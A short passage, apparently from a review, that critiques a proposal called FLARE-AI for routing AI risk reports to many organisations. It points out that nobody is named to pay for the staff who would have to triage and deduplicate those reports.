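Those queues need staff, however, which a reporting form doesn't provide. FLARE-AI makes it easy to send one report to a dozen organisations, but each of them then has to read it. A coordinator that removed duplicates first would save the organisations much of that work, but it would need chemists and biologists as well as security engineers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to pay for the bounties but don't say who would pay the analysts.
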